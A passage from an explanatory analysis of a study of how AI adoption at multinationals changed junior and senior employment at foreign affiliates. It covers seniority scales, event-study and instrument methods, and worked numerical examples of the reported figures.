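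The published figures allow a rough guess at the size of the junior group, because the change in the junior share depends on how fast each group grew and on the starting share. Business Standard reports growth rates of 6.7% for seniors and −3% for juniors, and a 1.9-point fall in the junior share. If every affiliate started with the same junior share, that share would have to be about 28% or about 73% to fit these numbers. If affiliates differed, the average could lie anywhere in between. This assumes that all three figures come from the same affiliates and the same comparison. If they do, juniors make up more than a quarter of the workforce, which is probably too many for the group to contain only interns and recent graduates.

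### Titles, experience, pay and scores

Job title is the simplest way to rank workers, but many titles, such as "engineer", don't indicate rank the way "junior accountant" or "finance director" does.

Years of experience are easier to compare across languages, since a researcher only has to count the years since someone's first job. But a nurse with fifteen years on the same ward may hold the same post as a colleague who started last month. A researcher using pay would have to rank people within each occupation and country, because a junior software engineer can earn more than a senior receptionist. People also rarely put their pay on a public profile.

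Companies that sell workforce data combine several kinds of information into a seniority score. Revelio Labs, for example, sorts jobs into seven levels. In law, a paralegal is at level 1 (entry level), a legal adviser at level 2 (junior), an attorney at level 3 (associate or analyst), a lead lawyer at level 4 (manager) and a partner at level 6 (executive). Level 5 is for directors, and level 7 is for roles such as chief financial officer. Chandar and Klein Teeselink do not indicate in the abstract that they use this scale, but it shows the choices any such scale involves.

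Revelio Labs predicts a worker's seniority from their title, company, industry, age, previous seniority and job history. The extra information helps with a title like "engineer", which can be junior or senior. But two people with the same title can get different scores because one is older, and a person's score could rise over the years even if their job never changed. A study that used such a score would partly be measuring age.

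### Where the line falls

A researcher has to decide which of the seven levels count as junior, and the choice can reverse a result. For example, an affiliate might have 100 employees, with 20 at entry level, 30 at junior level, 30 associates and analysts, and 20 managers or above. If it adopts AI and hires six more associates, the junior share falls from 50% to 47% when "junior" means the bottom two levels, but rises from 80% to 81% when it means the bottom three.

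The line between junior and senior also affects what "growth in senior employment" means. If associates count as senior, that growth could consist largely of people with three or four years' experience, whom a graduate might hope to join soon. If only managers count, the graduate would have to wait much longer. The best check would be to report the change at every level separately. Otherwise, Chandar and Klein Teeselink could move the line up and down by one level and see whether the junior share still falls.

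### One title, several ranks

A single seniority scale is hard to apply across industries because the same title, such as "associate", can mean different ranks. In many American shops, a sales associate serves customers and may be in their first job. At an investment bank, an associate ranks above an analyst and usually has a business degree or a few years' experience. At a law firm, an associate is a qualified lawyer who isn't yet a partner, and may be a beginner or have eight years in the job.

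The same title also means different things in different countries. A law graduate who joins a big firm in New York usually starts as an associate. In London, she would typically first spend two years as a trainee solicitor. A scale based on titles that counted associates as senior would classify her as senior in New York and junior in London, although her degree and lack of experience are the same.

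Translation makes it even harder to infer seniority from job titles. In France, newly qualified engineers often start with the status of *cadre*, which dictionaries translate as "executive" or "manager". Large Japanese companies have traditionally promoted people by length of service, so a title there may reflect how long someone has stayed more than what they do.

Knowing the industry is enough to distinguish an associate at a shop from an associate at a bank. Distinguishing an associate in London from one in New York requires knowing the country, which Revelio does not list among the inputs to its score, although a person's company and job history may partly make up for that. Another solution is to rank each title by how many years people usually take to reach it, separately for each industry and country. That requires many profiles, though, and a small country may have only a few people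 with a given title in a given industry.

Comparing affiliates within one country limits the error from misclassified workers, because a scale that wrongly counts new French engineers as managers does so at both adopters and control affiliates. But the average over 41 countries still combines slightly different groups of workers, and a difference between two countries may partly reflect who counts as junior in each.

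### Junior, young, new or low-paid

"Junior workers", "young workers", "first jobs" and "low-paid jobs" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Suppose Marta, a 41-year-old who spent fifteen years as a journalist, retrains and joins a multinational's Polish affiliate as a junior software developer, on a salary above the national average. She is junior and her 25-year-old team leader, Piotr, is senior if workers are sorted by post, but the labels are reversed if they are sorted by age.

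People like Marta aren't rare. Adecco Group (2026), a staffing company, reports that entry-level job postings fell by 29% worldwide in 2024. It points out that this affects women returning from a career break and experienced workers who have to start again in entry-level jobs, as well as graduates.

The difference between junior and young matters when comparing the new study with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose "19% gap" concerns people aged 22 to 25. If an affiliate stopped hiring career changers like Marta, its junior share would fall but its employment of 22- to 25-year-olds wouldn't change. If it promoted a 24-year-old to a senior job, it would have one fewer junior but the same number of workers in that age group.

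A hiring freeze also affects the two measures at different speeds. Suppose a company hires ten 22-year-olds a year, promotes them to senior posts after eight years, and nobody leaves. It has 80 juniors, 40 of whom are 22 to 25. If it hires nobody for a year, ten people turn 26 and the youngest group shrinks by 25%. Ten juniors are also promoted, but that shrinks the junior group by only 12.5%. Workers age out of the youngest group automatically, but they stay in junior posts until they are promoted or leave. An age-based study can therefore find a larger decline than a study of junior posts, even if both describe the same cut in hiring.

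### How the junior share falls without a cut in junior hiring

A firm with 100 employees, 40 of them junior, has a junior share of 40%. The table shows five ways that share could fall. Each row starts from this same firm, and nothing else changes.

| What happens | Juniors | Seniors | Junior share | What employment records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm promotes five juniors and hires nobody | 35 | 65 | 35.0% | Five people with new titles at the same firm |
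| The firm gives five juniors senior titles for the same work | 35 | 65 | 35.0% | Five people with new titles at the same firm |
| Five more juniors leave than usual | 35 | 60 | 36.8% | Five extra end dates |
| The firm hires ten more seniors | 40 | 70 | 36.4% | Ten extra start dates in senior jobs |
| The firm hires five fewer juniors than usual | 35 | 60 | 36.8% | Five missing start dates in junior jobs |

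Only the last row involves a cut in junior hiring. In the first row, the same 100 people still work at the firm, and five of them have been promoted from junior to senior. But a researcher who saw only the headcounts would find that junior employment had fallen by 12.5% and senior employment had risen by 8.3%, and might conclude that the firm was replacing its juniors.

AI could speed up promotions, because a junior who uses it well may be ready for harder work sooner. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned in summer 2026. About 9% reported a promotion or other advancement that they believed was related to AI, three times as many as reported losing a job to it. Some may have been due for a promotion anyway, and "advancement" need not mean a move to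 a senior post. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who could follow individual careers, found only a slight rise in promotions at American firms that adopted AI.

Promotion alone also can't explain everything Chandar and Klein Teeselink found. Promoting someone doesn't change a firm's total headcount, and they report tentative evidence that total employment grew. If it did, adopters' affiliates must also have hired more people or kept more of their existing workers than the control affiliates did.

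### New titles for old work, and old titles for new work

Title inflation, in which people get a grander title for the same work, is harder to rule out. A firm that can't afford raises may turn its analysts into "senior analysts" to stop them from leaving. Employees can also change the titles on their public profiles without asking. Adding the word "senior" may be enough to move someone from the junior group to the senior group, since Revelio gives "Senior Tax Accountant" as an example of level 3, one step above its junior level.

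The comparison with control affiliates can't remove this effect if adopting AI itself leads a firm to rewrite its titles, for instance by making several analysts "AI leads" during a reorganization. Pay data would help, because a real promotion usually comes with a raise, but the profiles show only the new title. The Danish wage register that Bonin and colleagues used could show whether pay rose when a title changed, if job titles were added to it.

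A job can also keep its title while the work changes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) used language models to score more than nine million American job postings from 2021 to 2025 by how exposed the advertised work was to generative AI. A substantial part of the change in exposure over those years came from changes in the tasks of jobs that firms kept advertising. For junior jobs, changes in which jobs firms advertised and changes in the tasks within them both mattered. The study doesn't tie the shift to any particular firm's adoption of AI, but it suggests that a "junior analyst" in 2025 may do work that a more experienced colleague did in 2021. If adopters gave their juniors harder work without changing their titles, the junior share would not reflect that change.

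### Growth at the top

A firm's junior share can also fall while it adds juniors, if it adds seniors at a faster rate. Anthropic's study of its own staff, which Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) summarizes, found that the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, while the company as a whole tripled in size. If the technical staff also tripled, a group of 100 with 21 juniors would have grown to 300 with 42 juniors, doubling the number of juniors.

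Hiring changed more sharply, with juniors falling from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires to 9%. The company was hiring more technical staff overall, but it was hiring fewer juniors unless total technical hiring had at least tripled. So the number of juniors on staff could have doubled over the whole period even though junior hiring was falling by the end. Anthropic builds AI and has grown unusually fast, so it isn't representative of the average multinational, but the same arithmetic applies to any affiliate that is expanding.

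Most of these cases can be separated using employment records with job titles, but the records don't show whether a new title reflects a real promotion or whether someone who left quit or lost the job. The abstract gives no such breakdown. A researcher could produce one by taking everyone who held a junior post when a company adopted AI and comparing where they were two years later with where juniors at the control affiliates were. If a larger share of the adopters' juniors had reached senior posts at the same affiliate, promotion or title inflation would explain part of the shift. If the shares were equal and senior employment had still grown faster at the adopters, the extra seniors would have come mainly from outside, or fewer of the existing ones would have left.

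## How does comparing foreign affiliates help isolate the effect of AI?

Measuring AI's effect on a company's workforce requires estimating how that workforce would have changed without AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink estimate this using an "instrumented event study" of multinationals' foreign affiliates. An event study compares two groups in each period before and after an event, in this case AI adoption. They add an instrument because companies may adopt AI for reasons that also change their hiring.

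The abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* does not include the equation, identify the instrument, or give a figure for how strongly the instrument affects adoption. It also does not explain how the control affiliates were chosen or how the study handles companies that adopted at different dates, and it reports no pre-adoption trends or robustness checks. Both methods have a standard form, though, so we can work out what the result depends on.

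### Comparing changes before and after adoption

A standard event-study equation for the junior share would be:

S(i, t) = a(i) + g(c, t) + Σ β(k) × D(i, t, k) + e(i, t)

- S(i, t) is the junior share at affiliate i in quarter t.
- a(i) is a constant for each affiliate. It absorbs permanent differences, such as a call center having more juniors than a design office.
- g(c, t) is an adjustment for country c in quarter t. It absorbs anything that moves the junior share equally at all affiliates in a country, such as a recession in Brazil.
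- D(i, t, k) equals 1 if the company that owns affiliate i adopted AI exactly k quarters before quarter t, and 0 otherwise. It is always 0 for control affiliates. Negative values of k stand for quarters before adoption.
- β(k) is the number the researcher wants. It measures how far the gap between adopters' affiliates and control affiliates has moved since the last quarter before adoption.
- e(i, t) is whatever the other terms don't explain.

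The symbol Σ means adding up the terms for every value of k except −1, which is the last quarter before adoption and the baseline. The invented figures below show how this works.

| Quarters since adoption | Junior share, adopters' affiliates | Junior share, control affiliates | Gap (points) | β (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 42.0% | 45.0% | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| −4 | 41.4% | 44.5% | −3.1 | −0.1 |
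| −1 | 41.0% | 44.0% | −3.0 | 0 (baseline) |
| +4 | 39.6% | 43.5% | −3.9 | −0.9 |
| +8 | 38.0% | 43.0% | −5.0 | −2.0 |

The junior share falls by 3 percentage points at adopters' affiliates and by 1 percentage point at the control affiliates between the baseline and the eighth quarter after adoption. The estimated effect is therefore a decline of 2 percentage points.

Subtracting the controls' change can greatly affect the estimate. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research studied 5,414 multinationals, some of which adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. At the firms that never adopted it, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. A researcher who looked only at adopters could easily have blamed Copilot for a similar slowdown at those firms.

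### What the quarters before adoption can show

The values of β before adoption test the comparison. If they are close to zero, the junior share was moving the same way in both groups, which makes it more plausible that it would have kept doing so without AI. If they drift steadily downward, the junior share at adopters' affiliates was already falling relative to the share at other affiliates.

This test is worth running because Raymond and Dillon found that the firms that later adopted Copilot were growing faster and had a lower junior share even before its launch. The term a(i) absorbs the difference in level but not in growth.

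Passing the test is reassuring only if the estimates are precise. Suppose the junior share at adopters' affiliates had been drifting down by 0.1 points a quarter relative to the controls. That adds up to 0.7 points between the eighth quarter before adoption and the last quarter before it. If each estimate has a margin of error of 1 point, the researcher would see nothing unusual. But if the drift continued, it would add another 0.9 points by the eighth quarter after adoption, almost half of the 1.9-point fall that Business Standard reports.

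The margin of error is also easy to understate in a study of multinationals. A company with affiliates in twenty countries may have made a single decision to adopt AI, and if it reorganized at the same time, the reorganization will affect all twenty. The affiliates are then closer to one observation than to twenty. Researchers usually account for this by allowing the unexplained variation to be correlated across a company's affiliates when they calculate the margin of error, which makes it wider.

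### Choosing comparable affiliates

A control affiliate should at least be in the same country as the adopter's affiliate, because the g(c, t) term removes the effects of national conditions only from comparisons between affiliates in the same country.

The comparison can also mislead if the two affiliates employ people in different occupations. Raymond and Dillon estimate that economic contractions in particular occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. If adopters' affiliates employ mostly programmers and the controls mostly salespeople, part of the gap between them will reflect those contractions instead of AI. Matching on industry helps, but a bank's software center and its branches are in the same industry and have very different staff.

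Researchers should match affiliates on characteristics measured before adoption. If AI leads an affiliate to grow from 100 employees to 120, matching it with controls that also ended up with 120 would select controls that grew for some other reason and hide the effect.

Two affiliates in São Paulo could have the same size, occupations and junior share even though only one of their parents adopted AI. The reason only one did may be something that job postings and employment records don't contain, such as a new chief executive with plans for the whole company.

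Closely matched affiliates may also compete for the same workers. Suppose two affiliates in São Paulo each have 50 juniors and 50 seniors, and the adopter's affiliate hires five seniors away from the control. If nothing else changes, the junior share falls to 47.6% at the adopter's affiliate and rises to 52.6% at the control. About half of the resulting 5-point gap comes from the control's loss. Using controls in another city would reduce this problem, but they would have less in common with the adopter's affiliate.

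### Companies adopt at different dates

The event-study equation has a single β(4), so it assumes that AI has the same effect four quarters after adoption whether a company adopted in 2023 or 2025. That is unlikely, because AI improved so much in between.

If the assumption fails, companies that adopted early can distort the estimate for later ones. Suppose company A adopts AI at the start of 2023, but its junior share only begins to fall in 2025, when the models are good enough. Company B adopts at the start of 2025, and the junior share at both companies drops by 1 percentage point that year. Comparing B with A over 2025 shows no effect, although AI lowered the junior share at both. An ordinary regression relies partly on comparisons like this one.

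The Danish evidence suggests that employment at early adopters keeps changing after they adopt AI. Bonin and colleagues found that firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 6% further behind their earlier employment path than non-adopters after two years, and 11% by late 2025. Such firms would be a poor baseline for a company that adopted in 2025. Bonin and colleagues avoid mixing early and late adopters by following only the firms that started in 2023. Raymond and Dillon study firms that adopt at different dates, and they compare earlier adopters with firms that have not yet adopted.

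With the 41-country data, a researcher could group companies by the quarter in which they adopted AI, estimate the effect for each group using only affiliates of companies that had not adopted it as controls, and then average the results. Chandar and Klein Teeselink mention "control affiliates," which is consistent with this approach but does not show that they used it.

Because companies adopted AI at different times, different companies also contribute to each β. The data end in March 2026, so only companies that adopted by early 2024 have eight quarters of data afterward, and only those that adopted by early 2023 have twelve. If the effect seems to grow over time, that may be because the earliest adopters respond more strongly. Following the same companies throughout would show whether this is the reason, but it would exclude later adopters.

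Business Standard describes the growth in senior jobs as a change "over five years". This is most likely the period the data cover, not the time since companies adopted AI, because ChatGPT did not exist five years before March 2026.

### Why look in another country?

An event study alone can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that happen when a firm adopts it. For example, a German machine maker might buy AI tools just as it hires experienced engineers in Stuttgart for a large order.

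The company's Brazilian affiliate had no part in the German order, so it has no reason to hire more senior staff because of it. If head office extends the AI tools to Brazil and the junior share also falls there relative to other Brazilian affiliates, the order is a poor explanation for the fall. The same reasoning applies to local conditions in Germany. A shortage of engineering graduates in Stuttgart might push the parent toward AI and also reduce its junior hiring, but it wouldn't reduce the number of graduates in São Paulo.

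Comparing foreign affiliates also makes it less likely that an affiliate's own situation led to the adoption of AI. A Brazilian manager who is short of junior staff may adopt AI for that reason, and the shortage would then look like an effect of AI. If the Brazilian affiliate has 200 of the company's 50,000 employees, its hiring problems are less likely to influence head office's choice of software. But local conditions may well affect the decision when an affiliate is large, such as when an American company has a third of its engineers in India.

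None of this helps with causes that affect the whole company at once, such as a worldwide expansion.

### What the instrument might be

An instrument is a factor that affects employment only through AI adoption. The researcher uses only the part of adoption that this factor explains, which excludes adoption that followed from a company's own hiring plans.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink's abstract fits two different designs. They may use the parent company's AI adoption as an instrument for the affiliate's adoption, or they may use an outside factor to predict which parents adopt AI and then measure what happens at those companies' affiliates. Other studies of AI contain examples of such outside factors.

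*AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* (2026), a presentation of work in progress, uses the number of institutions doing AI research within 50, 100 and 200 kilometers of an establishment as an instrument for AI use. It counts only research from 2000 to 2015, before the study period, so firms' recent use of AI can't have caused the research. Being near a university city could help a business in many ways unrelated to AI, so the presentation repeats the exercise with veterinary research as a placebo. If veterinary institutions predicted AI use just as well, the instrument would be reflecting something other than AI expertise.

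*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a study of exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023, bases its instrument on firms' past hiring links with universities. A firm that had long recruited at a university that later trained many AI specialists would presumably find it easier to hire them. Raymond and Dillon use the dates when firms had to review their existing contracts with GitHub, the software platform that sells Copilot. A review is a convenient time to add Copilot because it already brings together the legal, security and finance staff who must approve new software. Firms had set these dates before Copilot existed.

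Combining an outside factor that influences AI adoption with a comparison of foreign affiliates would help separate AI's effect from that of the head office's local labor market. For example, a head office near an AI research center may adopt AI sooner, but such places also tend to have high salaries and many graduates, which could directly affect the office's share of junior workers. Those local conditions would have much less effect on graduates' salaries at an affiliate on another continent.

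If the parent's adoption is the instrument instead, anything that leads a parent to adopt AI and also changes staffing abroad would bias the result. An outside factor would cause this problem only if the factor itself were related to staffing abroad.

### From the instrument to an effect of AI

With an instrument, a researcher makes two comparisons and divides one by the other:

effect of AI = change in the junior share due to the instrument ÷ change in adoption due to the instrument

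Dividing the change in the junior share (the reduced form) by the change in adoption (the first stage) gives the Wald ratio.

For example, with the parent's adoption of AI as the instrument, suppose 60% of affiliates use AI if their parent has adopted it and 20% do otherwise, a first stage of 40 percentage points. Suppose also that the junior share is 1 percentage point lower at the affiliates of adopting parents. If the parent's adoption affects the junior share only through the affiliate's own use of AI, the whole difference comes from the 40% of affiliates that use AI because their parent adopted it. The junior share at those affiliates therefore falls by an average of 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5 percentage points.

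In Raymond and Dillon's study, for example, firms that had undergone a contract review a year earlier were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers per month. From these two comparisons, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39, at the firms that adopted it because of the review. Their estimate must involve more than dividing 7.6% by 0.20, which would give 38%, but it also attributes the whole fall in hiring to the minority of firms that adopted Copilot because of the review.

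The implied effect of using AI depends on whether Business Standard's 1.9-point fall in the junior share is the reduced form or the ratio. If it is the reduced form, it averages over all affiliates of adopting parents, including those that never used AI. With the invented 40-point first stage, the effect at an affiliate that did start using AI would be about 4.8 points. If 1.9 is already the ratio, the junior share at the average affiliate of an adopting parent would have fallen by less than 0.8 points.

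The ratio becomes unreliable when the first stage is small. If the parent's adoption raises affiliates' adoption by 40 points, with a margin of error of 6, the 1-point fall implies an effect of between about 2.2 and 2.9 points. If it raises their adoption by only 6 points, with a margin of 5, the same fall implies an effect of anywhere from 9 to 100 points. Economists report the strength of the first stage as an F-statistic, which grows as the first stage becomes larger relative to its uncertainty, and they traditionally look for a value above 10. In this example it would be about 170 for the 40-point first stage and less than 6 for the 6-point one.

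### Missed adoption can make the estimate too large

Missing some AI users shrinks the measured effect in a simple comparison but can inflate it when the researcher uses an instrument. If the researcher in the earlier illustration can identify only half of the AI-using affiliates from job advertisements, she finds AI at 30% of the affiliates of adopting parents and 10% of the others, a first stage of 20 points instead of 40. The junior share is still 1 point lower at the affiliates of adopting parents, because it comes from employment records. Dividing 1 by 0.20 gives an estimated reduction of 5 points, twice the true effect.

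Wrongly counting affiliates as AI users adds to the problem. If the errors are equally common whether or not the parent has adopted AI, the result is:

estimated effect = true effect ÷ (1 − share of AI-using affiliates missed − share of other affiliates wrongly counted)

With half of the users missed and 5% of the non-users wrongly counted, the estimate rises to about 5.6 points.

However, the errors may not be equally common. A head office that adopts AI might add a sentence about it to the template for every affiliate's job advertisements. The measured first stage could then be 80 points even if the true one is 40, and the estimate would fall to 1.25.

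Misclassifying parents is less of a problem when the parent's adoption is the instrument. If a quarter of the companies counted as non-adopters really use AI, the gap in affiliates' adoption shrinks from 40 points to 30, and the gap in the junior share from 1 point to 0.75. Dividing the second gap by the first still gives an effect of 2.5 points. But if an outside factor is the instrument and the researcher is estimating the effect of the parent's adoption, missing some adopting parents inflates the result, as missing adopting affiliates does here.

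Raymond and Dillon avoid most of these errors because GitHub's records show which firms bought Copilot. They could still miss a firm that used a rival coding assistant, but few firms did. In a 2023 survey they cite, 56% of software developers regularly used Copilot and 4.9% used its main competitor for business customers. They also argue that any missed use among the firms awaiting review would make their estimates too small. If those firms' hiring also fell because of a rival tool, the difference in hiring would shrink while the difference in Copilot purchases stayed the same.

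### Does AI spread from parents to affiliates?

The parent's adoption can serve as an instrument only if it makes affiliates more likely to use AI. Large companies' buying procedures suggest that it does. Raymond and Dillon report that legal, security and purchasing departments must approve new software before anyone can install it. Once firms bought Copilot, they generally gave it to most of their technical staff instead of a small team. A tool that head office approves can therefore reach an affiliate quickly, while an affiliate that wants a tool of its own may have to wait for permission.

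*AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* reports that machine learning was also more common among multinationals than among domestic firms between 2016 and 2022, even domestic firms with several plants. This could be because know-how spreads between countries within a company, but it could equally be because multinationals are larger and richer than most domestic firms. Machine learning in those years usually required specialists and a company's own data. A chatbot needs neither, so generative AI might spread to affiliates faster, or reach them without any help from head office. If it reached them without that help, the parent's adoption would make little difference to the affiliates' adoption, and the first stage would be weak.

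Evidence on the spread of generative AI specifically would be more useful. A researcher could use job postings to check whether affiliates begin to advertise AI work soon after their parent does, and sooner than comparable affiliates of other companies. That wouldn't be conclusive, since an affiliate might copy the wording of its parent's advertisements before changing how anyone works.

### Other ways a parent can change its affiliates

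The instrument is the parent's adoption, which must affect the affiliate's workforce only through AI. Economists call this condition the exclusion restriction. No statistical test can confirm that it holds, and it could fail in several ways.

A company may reorganize in every country at once. A new chief executive might buy AI licenses, close the graduate program and remove a layer of management in the same year. This matters particularly after the pandemic, when many companies were rethinking where and how their staff worked. Marette, Umana-Dajud and Vicard (2025), in *Multinationals Here and There*, use the pandemic as a natural experiment to study how multinationals adjusted employment across their foreign and domestic affiliates. The 41-country data begin in January 2021, in the middle of that adjustment. If companies that reorganized more also adopted AI more, a comparison of their affiliates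 would count some of the reorganization as an effect of AI.

Cost-cutting would not explain the main result well, though. A company that closes its graduate program ends up with fewer juniors, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew.

Growth shared across a company's affiliates is harder to dismiss as an explanation, especially at companies that build AI. If one of them launches a successful software product, its affiliates in London and Riyadh may hire experienced salespeople to sell it. Senior employment there would then grow, as the study found, even if nobody at the affiliates used AI. This seems to be the most serious threat to the design, and leaving out companies that sell AI products would be a sensible check.

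Parents and affiliates tend to grow together. In *Do Multinational Affiliates Globalise Labour Market Decisions of Parent Firms?*, Wu and Yu studied more than 6,000 parent companies and over 20,000 of their foreign subsidiaries. They found that larger foreign subsidiaries increased employment at the parent, and a falsification test suggested that shocks common to both did not explain this. Their result concerns the effect of subsidiaries on parents, but if parents also affect subsidiaries, AI could raise a German parent's sales and lead its Polish affiliate to make more components, even if the affiliate uses no AI.

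That would still be an effect of AI, but not of the affiliate's own use of it. The reduced form would correctly include it as part of what happens to affiliates when a parent adopts AI, but the ratio would be wrong because it attributes the whole change to affiliates that started using AI. In the earlier illustration, if 0.4 of the 1-point fall came from such links, the effect of AI use at the affiliate would be 1.5 points instead of 2.5.

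Offshoring raises the same difficulty. Suppose a British bank's accounting center in Kraków employs 100 juniors to process invoices. If AI lets the London office process them itself, the center will lose juniors without adopting AI. If AI makes it easier to hand work to people far away, the center might gain juniors instead. Raymond and Dillon looked for such shifts between firms' home countries and India, where many of the firms have their main offshore engineering teams. They found no evidence that Copilot shifted hiring toward India, and hiring there seemed to slow somewhat more than at headquarters. This is some evidence that AI did not send technical work abroad, but it doesn't show whether the work in India went to AI or back to headquarters, and it doesn't cover jobs such as invoice processing.

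A company's remote-work policy may also bias the comparison. *Organizational Technology Ladders* found that firms that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 were later more likely to mention generative AI in their postings, and the study's instrument suggests that remote work was a cause. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work predicted a lower junior share among new hires. If a multinational has the same remote-work policy in every country, the policy could both make the company look like an AI adopter and reduce junior hiring at its affiliates, and comparing affiliates abroad would not remove this effect.

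### Checks that would help

Raymond and Dillon tested for such problems by checking whether contract reviews affected technical hiring before Copilot was on sale, and whether they affected later hiring of accountants, who don't use a coding assistant. They found no effect in either case, which makes it less likely that reviews simply coincided with budget cuts or hiring freezes. Their results were similar when they accounted for separate trends by industry and firm size.

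Chandar and Klein Teeselink could run versions of the same checks, but accountants would be unsuitable for a study of generative AI in general because AI can help with much of their work. Cleaners or machine operators would be better. If affiliates of adopting companies also hired more senior people in those jobs than control affiliates did, general growth would be a more likely explanation than AI.

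Affiliates that can't use the parent's AI would provide an even more direct test. A tool may be unavailable in a country, or local rules may prevent a bank from sending customer data to it. If the junior share fell as much at those affiliates as at others, something other than their own use of AI must be responsible. Researchers would need enough such affiliates and would have to confirm that their staff weren't using another AI tool.

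The abstract reports that senior employment at adopters' affiliates shifted toward AI-exposed occupations. Growth across the whole business would not necessarily cause that shift, so the shift is some evidence that AI is the cause. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that adopters were launching new products, because a company launching software would also hire in exposed occupations.

### Which affiliates the estimate describes

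Even a perfect instrument reveals the effect only at the affiliates whose behavior it changes. Economists call these compliers.

In the illustration with a 40-point first stage, 20 of every 100 affiliates use AI whatever their parent does, perhaps because local managers are enthusiastic. Another 40 use it only if the parent has adopted it, and the remaining 40 don't use it in either case. The estimate of 2.5 points describes the 40 affiliates whose AI use depends on the parent. If AI lowered the junior share by 6 points at the 20 that always use it, the estimate would still be 2.5, because those affiliates use AI at both adopting and non-adopting parents. The average effect across all 60 affiliates that use AI when their parent has adopted it would then be about 3.7 points.

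Compliers may respond less or more than affiliates that chose AI for themselves. Managers who adopt AI because head office told them to may barely use it, but if head office also set a savings target, the response could be larger.

This interpretation also requires that the instrument never make an affiliate less likely to use AI. This requirement could fail if a parent approved one tool and banned all others, because an affiliate in a country where the approved tool wasn't available would have to give up whatever it had been using. The ratio would then no longer be a simple average of the effects at affiliates that adopted AI.

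A different instrument would have different compliers. Raymond and Dillon's estimate applies to large GitHub customers that bought Copilot earlier because a contract review came up, though 62% of the firms in their sample had bought it by mid-2025. If Chandar and Klein Teeselink used an outside factor such as nearby research, their compliers would be companies whose decision to adopt AI depended on that factor. This group would exclude companies that would have adopted AI anywhere and companies that would never adopt it.

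The estimate also leaves out employees in the company's home country, who may be most of its workforce. Head office might respond to AI differently because it does more research and management than the affiliates. And the result depends on how much weight each affiliate gets. If an office of 10 people counts as much as a center of 5,000, the estimate describes the average affiliate. Weighting the affiliates by size would show what happened where the average employee works.

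## What happened to junior and senior jobs after adoption?

At the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, senior employment grew and the junior share fell, compared with other affiliates. Junior employment seems to have dropped slightly. Business Standard reports the sizes of these changes but gives no margins of error. In the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink give no sizes but state some results more firmly than others.

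| Outcome | Reported change | How the abstract puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of the workforce | −1.9 points | Fell relative to control affiliates |
| Senior employment | +6.7% | Main source of the fall in the junior share |
| Junior employment | −3% | Not the main source of that fall |
| Total employment | No figure | "Suggestive evidence" of modest growth |
| Seniors' occupations | No figure | Shifted toward AI-exposed occupations |
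| Juniors' occupations | No figure | "Point estimates suggest" a shift away from them |
| Computer and mathematical roles | +0.8 points | No mention |

### Five years of growth, or a difference from other affiliates?

Business Standard reports that senior employment rose by 6.7% "over five years" at companies adopting AI, which sounds like ordinary growth. The abstract instead describes differences from control affiliates, so senior employment could have fallen at the adopting companies if it fell more at the control affiliates.

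Suppose senior employment at the control affiliates grew by 10%. If 6.7% is how much it grew at adopters' affiliates over the same period, they ended up 3% behind the controls, which would suggest that AI reduced senior employment. If 6.7% is instead the difference from the controls, senior employment at adopters' affiliates grew by about 17%.

Similarly, a 3% decline in junior employment could mean that adopters' affiliates added juniors, but more slowly than the control affiliates. If junior employment grew by 5% at the control affiliates and adopters' affiliates ended up 3% below that level, adopters' affiliates would still have about 2% more juniors than at the start.

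The figures are much more likely to be differences between adopters and non-adopters than ordinary growth rates. An event study estimates differences between groups, and Business Standard's opening sentence compares companies that use AI with companies that don't. If the 6.7% were ordinary growth over five years, it would be only about 1.3% a year, which would hardly be worth attributing to AI. But the abstract gives no growth rates for the control affiliates, so the number of juniors at adopters' affiliates could have risen or fallen.

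### Do the figures fit together?

The two employment changes imply a change in the junior share. The size of that change depends on how many juniors an affiliate would have had without AI. The table applies the reported changes to three affiliates that would each have had 100 employees without AI.

| Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors with AI | Total with AI | Fall in junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
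| 28 | 27.2 | 76.8 | 104.0 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 101.9 | 2.4 points |
| 73 | 70.8 | 28.8 | 99.6 | 1.9 points |

The first and last rows both match the reported fall of 1.9 points, but total employment grows by 4% in the first and falls by 0.4% in the last. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found tentative evidence of overall growth, which favors the first row. Total employment grows whenever juniors make up less than about 69% of the staff. If the 3% is rounded, a junior share anywhere from about 25% to 33% would fit.

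The two growth rates are compatible with any fall in the junior share up to about 2.4 points, so the reported fall of 1.9 points means only that the figures don't contradict each other.

The arithmetic also supports the claim that the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew. In the first row, if the affiliate had kept all 28 juniors, the share would still have fallen by 1.3 points. Senior growth therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the decline, as it does in the last row. The drop in the number of juniors accounts for the other third.

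Separate regressions for juniors, seniors and the junior share may not add up exactly, partly because affiliates start with different junior shares. Suppose 40% of affiliates start with a junior share of 15% and the rest with 50%. If the reported growth rates apply to all of them, the junior share falls by an average of 1.9 points and total employment grows by about 3%, although the average starting share is 36% rather than 28%.

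An affiliate with no juniors has no percentage growth in junior employment, so a regression on growth rates has to leave it out of the junior estimate. It still contributes to the senior estimate, which is another way the two samples differ.

Average growth across affiliates can even have the opposite sign from growth in total employment. If one affiliate goes from 10 seniors to 12 and another from 1,000 to 990, average growth is 9.5%, yet the two together employ eight fewer seniors. A regression that gives every affiliate equal weight would produce the 9.5% figure.

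### Why the junior share is the firmest result

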